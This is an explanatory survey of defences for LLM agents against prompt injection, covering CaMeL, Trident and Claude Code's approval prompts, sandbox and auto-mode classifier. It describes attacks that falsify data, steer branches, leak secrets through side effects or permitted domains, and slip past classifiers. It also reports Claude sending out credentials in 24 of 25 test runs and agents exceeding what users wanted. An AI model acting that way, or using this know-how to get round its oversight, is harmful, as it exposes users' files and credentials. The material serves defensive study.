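The first attack still possible is to falsify what the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole schedule. Tallam and Miller add that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file, and the person reading it might comply.

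An attacker can also influence which part of the program runs. If the program sends a draft when Bob's email is urgent and otherwise saves it, an attacker who makes the email look urgent can get the draft sent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there, which took about 40 branches per program on average. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's website. Policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning.

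Information can also leak through side effects. Suppose a program requests a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Whoever runs the website can learn n by counting the requests, even though none of them contains it. Tallam and Miller point out that errors and running times can reveal data in a similar way.

CaMeL has a strict mode for some of these leaks, in which labels also follow the conditions a program tests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tracking only the data is not enough for some plans. But Garby and colleagues found another gap, because the interpreter updates a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip that line, the unchanged value reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label. This is probably a smaller danger than a bad policy, since the program comes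 from the user's request and an outsider can't write it.

People have to write and maintain the policies, so mistakes are likely. Debenedetti and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with users who get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Willison admits that he has trouble thinking through security policies even after two decades of work on application security. A company with hundreds of tools can easily end up with inconsistent rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an open research problem, which is how to check that a policy matches what people intended.

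CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, while the program is running, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program against such rules before it starts, and ask the privileged model to repair any program that fails.

Finally, the labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which every agent used CaMeL without policies. The coordinator put text from a database into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database made the messaging agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy is to send instructions and data separately and preserve the labels. In their tests, this lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but it also lowered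 the task completion rate on a separate benchmark by about three percentage points.

### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six ways to keep untrusted text from triggering a harmful action. CaMeL is their example of the fifth, code-then-execute. The others are easier to build but suit fewer tasks:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Any further step that depends on a result |
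| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything | Changes of plan; an attacker can still alter what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Comparing the documents' full text |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers without seeing them | Planning based on the text; an attacker can still supply a false value |
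| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it reads anything | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model answers | Answers that need the request's exact wording |

The action-selector pattern is enough for a customer-service bot that only has to link to an order or a settings page, and labels would add work without any benefit. Map-reduce suits an agent that collects invoices from a folder. At worst, a hostile file would be counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real one. CaMeL is worth the extra work when one task combines several tools and private data has to go to some people but not others.

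### Making the guarantee cheaper

Planning in advance lowers task completion less when the model is better. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest.

Another way is to declare exceptions before the agent reads anything. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that first practises on simulated tools. Its program can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for a particular use, such as payment details from a file the user named. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both when the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file specified. Randori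 runs in a language whose information-flow guarantee has a computer-checked proof.

Neither approach helps much when the agent's steps have to depend on the text it reads. *Trident*, from November 2026, gives the example of a user whose manager has forwarded a caterer's email. The user asks the agent to handle the caterer's request and pay from the team account. CaMeL's privileged model would have to write the program without information about whether the caterer wants a payment, a reply or both.

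Trident divides the work among three models. The planner never reads untrusted text, while the data model reads it but has no permissions. Before the others see the email, the policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and the company's general rules. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the models produce.

The planner can revise its plan, but it learns about the email only through questions with a limited set of answers. A question with *k* possible answers uses log₂ *k* bits of a budget, so asking whether the email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. Together, the two answers have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, and an attacker can at most choose among them. Free text, such as the amount or a draft reply, stays hidden from the planner. The account number has to come from the company's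 own supplier records, so the attacker can't insert a different one.

Let *β* be the budget for answers and *σ* the budget for signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the user's input and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can cause at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of visible actions. A second guarantee is that every call must pass the administrator's general rules, which neither the agent nor the user can override. Both guarantees have computer-checked proofs.

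The first one is loose in practice. On the paper's own benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Twenty-four bits allow about 17 million sequences, and a single bit can be enough to cause harm if the rules permit a harmful action. The experiments also set the budgets too high to stop anything, so the measured security came from the hidden text, the rules and the users' approvals.

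That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the text determines part of the plan:

| Model and defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.012 |
| GPT-4.1, CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% | $0.034 |
| GPT-4.1, Trident | 68.0% | 54.2% | 0–4.1% | $0.119 |
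| Sonnet 4.5, none | 86.6% | 58.9% | 12.9% | $0.053 |
| Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL | 46.4% | 8.8% | 0% | $0.076 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Trident | 79.4% | 64.4% | 0–3.4% | $0.144 |

Trident's attack figure is zero if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action. The higher figure applies if the user approves everything, and attacks designed against Trident raised it to 10.0% with GPT-4.1.

Trident recovers much of the lost utility, but it costs more than CaMeL and needs the user's help. It asked for approval about once per attacked ReplanInject run. The comparison somewhat favors Trident, because the test granted every request, whereas a refusal by CaMeL's policy ended the run. Still, Trident completed about half or more of the attacked tasks with at most one approval. It did worst when the email decided which actions to take, because the attacker's request then looks like another request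 from the caterer.

### Permissions that depend on a value's origin

The equivalence assumption treats an agent's permissions as one bundle that an attacker either holds or doesn't. That is too coarse for CaMeL. In AgentDojo's office setting, an agent has 24 tools, and the assumption credits a stranger with all of them. If the agent uses CaMeL and runs a program *P*, the stranger can cause at most

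{ calls that *P* can make with values he influences, and that the policy allows }

The program for Bob's document makes three kinds of tool call, and its policy keeps the budget from anyone who may not read it.

The assumption is still useful if the designer applies it only to the quarantined model, setting *p* to one and assuming that the attacker chooses every value the model returns. The damage *D* is then the most harm any of those values could do in this particular program. For Bob's document, the worst outcome is that Bob receives the wrong file. A program that pays the amount on an invoice could lose the whole account balance, unless the policy sets a cap.

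This calculation holds only if an attacker can't change the interpreter, the labels or the policies. The labels must also be correct. If an administrator marks a shared folder as trusted but a stranger can write to it, the stranger's text reaches the planner with the user's authority.

### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone who can write to the emails, files or web pages that the quarantined model reads. The privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools.
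- What the agent was permitted to do: make the tool calls in a program written before it read anything, with arguments whose origin and readers satisfy the policy.
- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: false values and summaries, a choice among the program's branches, and some leaks through side effects. In reruns on AgentDojo with policies on, no attack succeeded.
- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts that the attacker can use every tool for any purpose, which is far too much for the agent as a whole. It remains a sound assumption about the model that reads untrusted text.

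## Claude Code: approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic approval

CaMeL works when a model can plan a task before it reads anything. A coding agent usually can't, because it has to run the tests, read the errors and decide what to change next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this on the developer's own computer through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Many of the files it opens, such as a library's documentation or a proposed code change, come from strangers.

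A shell command has all the access of the user who runs it. It can read every project on the computer, delete files, and use the keys that log the user in to servers and cloud accounts. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this inherited access ambient authority. Goel's test agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs without safeguards. Under the equivalence assumption, whoever wrote a file that Claude Code reads has the same access to the computer as the user.

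Anthropic first asked users to approve commands, then built a sandbox to confine them, and later let a classifier approve them.

### Approval prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, it still asks before most such actions, but it runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge these requests because they know what shell commands do. But Anthropic also points out that an approved command can write anywhere the user can.

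Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an approval rate of roughly 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may think harder about an occasional large decision than about many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

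In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers may be more careful on their own computers, and Anthropic had a new product to justify. Neither objection explains the decline as prompts accumulated, which researchers call approval fatigue.

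Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions much more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of seven kinds of action.

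Prompts also show users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the user's review of the agent's actions. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a script, for example, shows the script's name but not the code inside it.

Many users eventually turn off some or all approval prompts. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts switched off. About half of active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

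### The sandbox

Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands to Claude Code in 2025 and wrote that it should keep the computer secure even if an attacker had manipulated Claude Code. This applies the equivalence assumption. Because any command may be the attacker's, the operating system confines all of them, and Claude Code can then run most of them without asking the user for approval.

Anthropic describes the current version, which works as follows:

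1. Claude Code starts each command inside the sandbox, and any program the command starts stays inside too.
2. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost the whole computer unless the user blocks more.
3. The command has no direct connection to the network. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the requested address with a list of permitted ones.
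4. The list starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before a command contacts a new address.

A private file leaks when a command can both read it and send it to a place where the attacker can collect it. Let *F* be the private files a command can read, and *H* the addresses it can contact from which the attacker could collect data. The possible leaks are the pairs in

*F* × *H*

If either set is empty, nothing can leak directly. In practice users need limits on both files and network addresses:

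- With file limits alone, *H* includes the attacker's own server. The default settings let commands read the user's login keys, so the keys leak. Even a strict limit on reading would leave the project's source code and any passwords in it, because the agent needs the project to do its work.
- With network limits alone, *H* starts empty, but the attacker can enlarge it. A command that can write anywhere can alter a file that the user's next terminal window runs automatically, outside the sandbox and with full network access. The keys then leak a little later.

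For the same reason, the sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings.

Users can make *F* smaller by keeping credentials away from the agent. They can block commands from reading a credential, or have Claude Code mask it. If it is masked, a command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value when a request goes to an address the user has chosen. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine where Claude works. The machine holds a short-lived substitute for that session, and a proxy attaches the real credential outside the machine.

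A hijacked agent can still use a masked credential during the session, for example to change the user's projects on GitHub. But it can't leak the credential for someone to use two weeks later, as probably happened with Cline's publishing token.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A session with 60 prompts would then have about 10, few enough that the user might still be reading them. But the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so confining the agent matters more than the user's extra attention.

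A list of permitted addresses can allow more than it appears to. A researcher outside Anthropic found this problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine. A hostile file made Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers, which Cowork must contact to work, were on the list. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. It now treats each permitted address as permission to use everything that address offers. EchoLeak showed the same about Microsoft's approved domains. Cowork's proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

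Claude Code's sandbox has other gaps. It is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. It confines shell commands, but not Claude's built-in file and web tools or the local programs that connect Claude to other services. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, unless the user turns this option off. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox not enough for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine, or a version of the sandbox that covers the whole program.

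### Automatic approval

Sandboxes take work to configure, and some common tools, such as Docker, don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to switching off approval prompts. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August and is now the usual starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

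Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. File reads and project edits mostly skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the web pages and files Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations either, so a hijacked Claude can't use them to get an action approved. A separate detector checks incoming content and warns Claude about likely injections.

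The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. It then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions, which lowers that figure to 0.4%. But the second step also clears some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On artificial attempts to leak data, the share missed rises from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Anthropic has published error rates in both directions:

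| Test | Number of actions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, since Claude can try another way. The 17% miss rate is more worrying, though it is uncertain because 9 misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

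The case for auto mode depends on what people would do without it. Anthropic says it is a substantial improvement for someone who has switched off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The study of testers suggests that few people check that carefully. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

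Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is harder to interpret. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also developed against an older model rather than the classifier. In a separate test with attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

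A hijacked agent can try more than once. Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of approval, at least one of three would get through 30% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 90%.

According to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that an attacker could still get Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode. The attack worked through the environment in which Claude ran its code, and a reader pointed out to Willison that the model hadn't followed any malicious instruction. The equivalence assumption therefore has to cover anyone who can influence the files and programs an agent's commands use, even if the model never reads anything that person wrote. A sandbox still helps, because it confines the harmful code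 however it came to run.

### Is a classifier enough?

Anthropic staff told Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and the product manager Cat Wu said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic is more careful in its written advice. It tells users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers describe the classifier as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

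Willison trusts deterministic limits on files and network connections far more than a model's judgement. He noted in March that auto mode lets Claude install the libraries a project lists, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who had compromised one of them. After Rehberger's report, he agreed that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

In the formula *p* × *D*, the classifier lowers *p*, the chance that a harmful command runs, and the sandbox lowers *D*, the damage it can do. A lower *p* is often enough when the user is present and can reverse the damage. If Claude ruins a file in a project with saved versions, the user can restore it. But saved versions can't bring back a secret that has left the computer, as UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* make clear.

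An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 supports the stricter position. A researcher sent an employee a plausible request to run a prompt that included a step sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking access to the server or the credential file would have prevented the leak.

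The sandbox alone isn't ideal either, because it doesn't check whether the user wanted an action it permits. A sandboxed command can delete the whole project, and if it is allowed to contact GitHub, it may be able to overwrite shared work there. The classifier can catch some of these mistakes. For unattended work, the sensible arrangement is to run the whole agent in a sandbox with the classifier on. Anthropic's defaults leave the classifier on but the sandbox off.

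When the sandbox is combined with auto mode, Claude can request extra network addresses for a single command, and the classifier decides whether to allow them. The network limit then depends on a model's judgement again. Users can prevent this by turning on Claude Code's optional strict list.

### One task under three settings

Suppose a maintainer asks Claude Code to review a stranger's proposed code change, install the libraries it needs and run its tests. The tests are part of the change, so running them means running the stranger's code. Setting *p* to one is reasonable here, because the stranger's code runs even if the model resists every injection.

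The computer also holds the maintainer's login keys. The sandbox uses its default file limits, and the maintainer has restricted Claude's other tools in the same way.

| Setting | What the stranger's code can reach | What the maintainer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Every file and login on the computer, any website, and every service the logins open | Nothing |
| Sandbox without network | Most files for reading and the project for writing. Nothing leaves during the run, but a secret copied into the project could leave if the maintainer later publishes it | New libraries, online documentation, sending the result to GitHub, and tests that need an outside service |
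| Sandbox with two permitted addresses, GitHub and a package registry | The same files, plus anything the two sites accept, including uploads to the stranger's own account | Other websites, and some time spent maintaining the list |

The third setting restores most of the lost function, but GitHub accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so it also restores a way to steal the keys. The maintainer could block commands from reading the keys and replace both sites with an internal copy of the package registry, which the stranger can't read. Claude could then install libraries and run the tests, and the maintainer would review the result before sending it to GitHub. The remaining danger is hostile code in the project, which would run with full access if the maintainer later started it outside the sandbox.

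### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone whose code, documentation, libraries or web pages Claude Code uses, and anyone who persuades the user to paste in a prompt.
- What the agent was permitted to do: with full access, run any command the user can. In the sandbox, run commands that change the project and contact permitted addresses. In auto mode without a sandbox, run any command the classifier allows.
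- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: with full access, the user's files and logins. In the sandbox, control of the project and whatever can leave through a permitted address. In tests, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs, and the classifier allowed 11% of dangerous commands.
- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts the loss of the whole computer, which is the right worst case for full access and for auto mode alone. The sandbox reduces that worst case, provided that the designer counts everything each permitted address can do.
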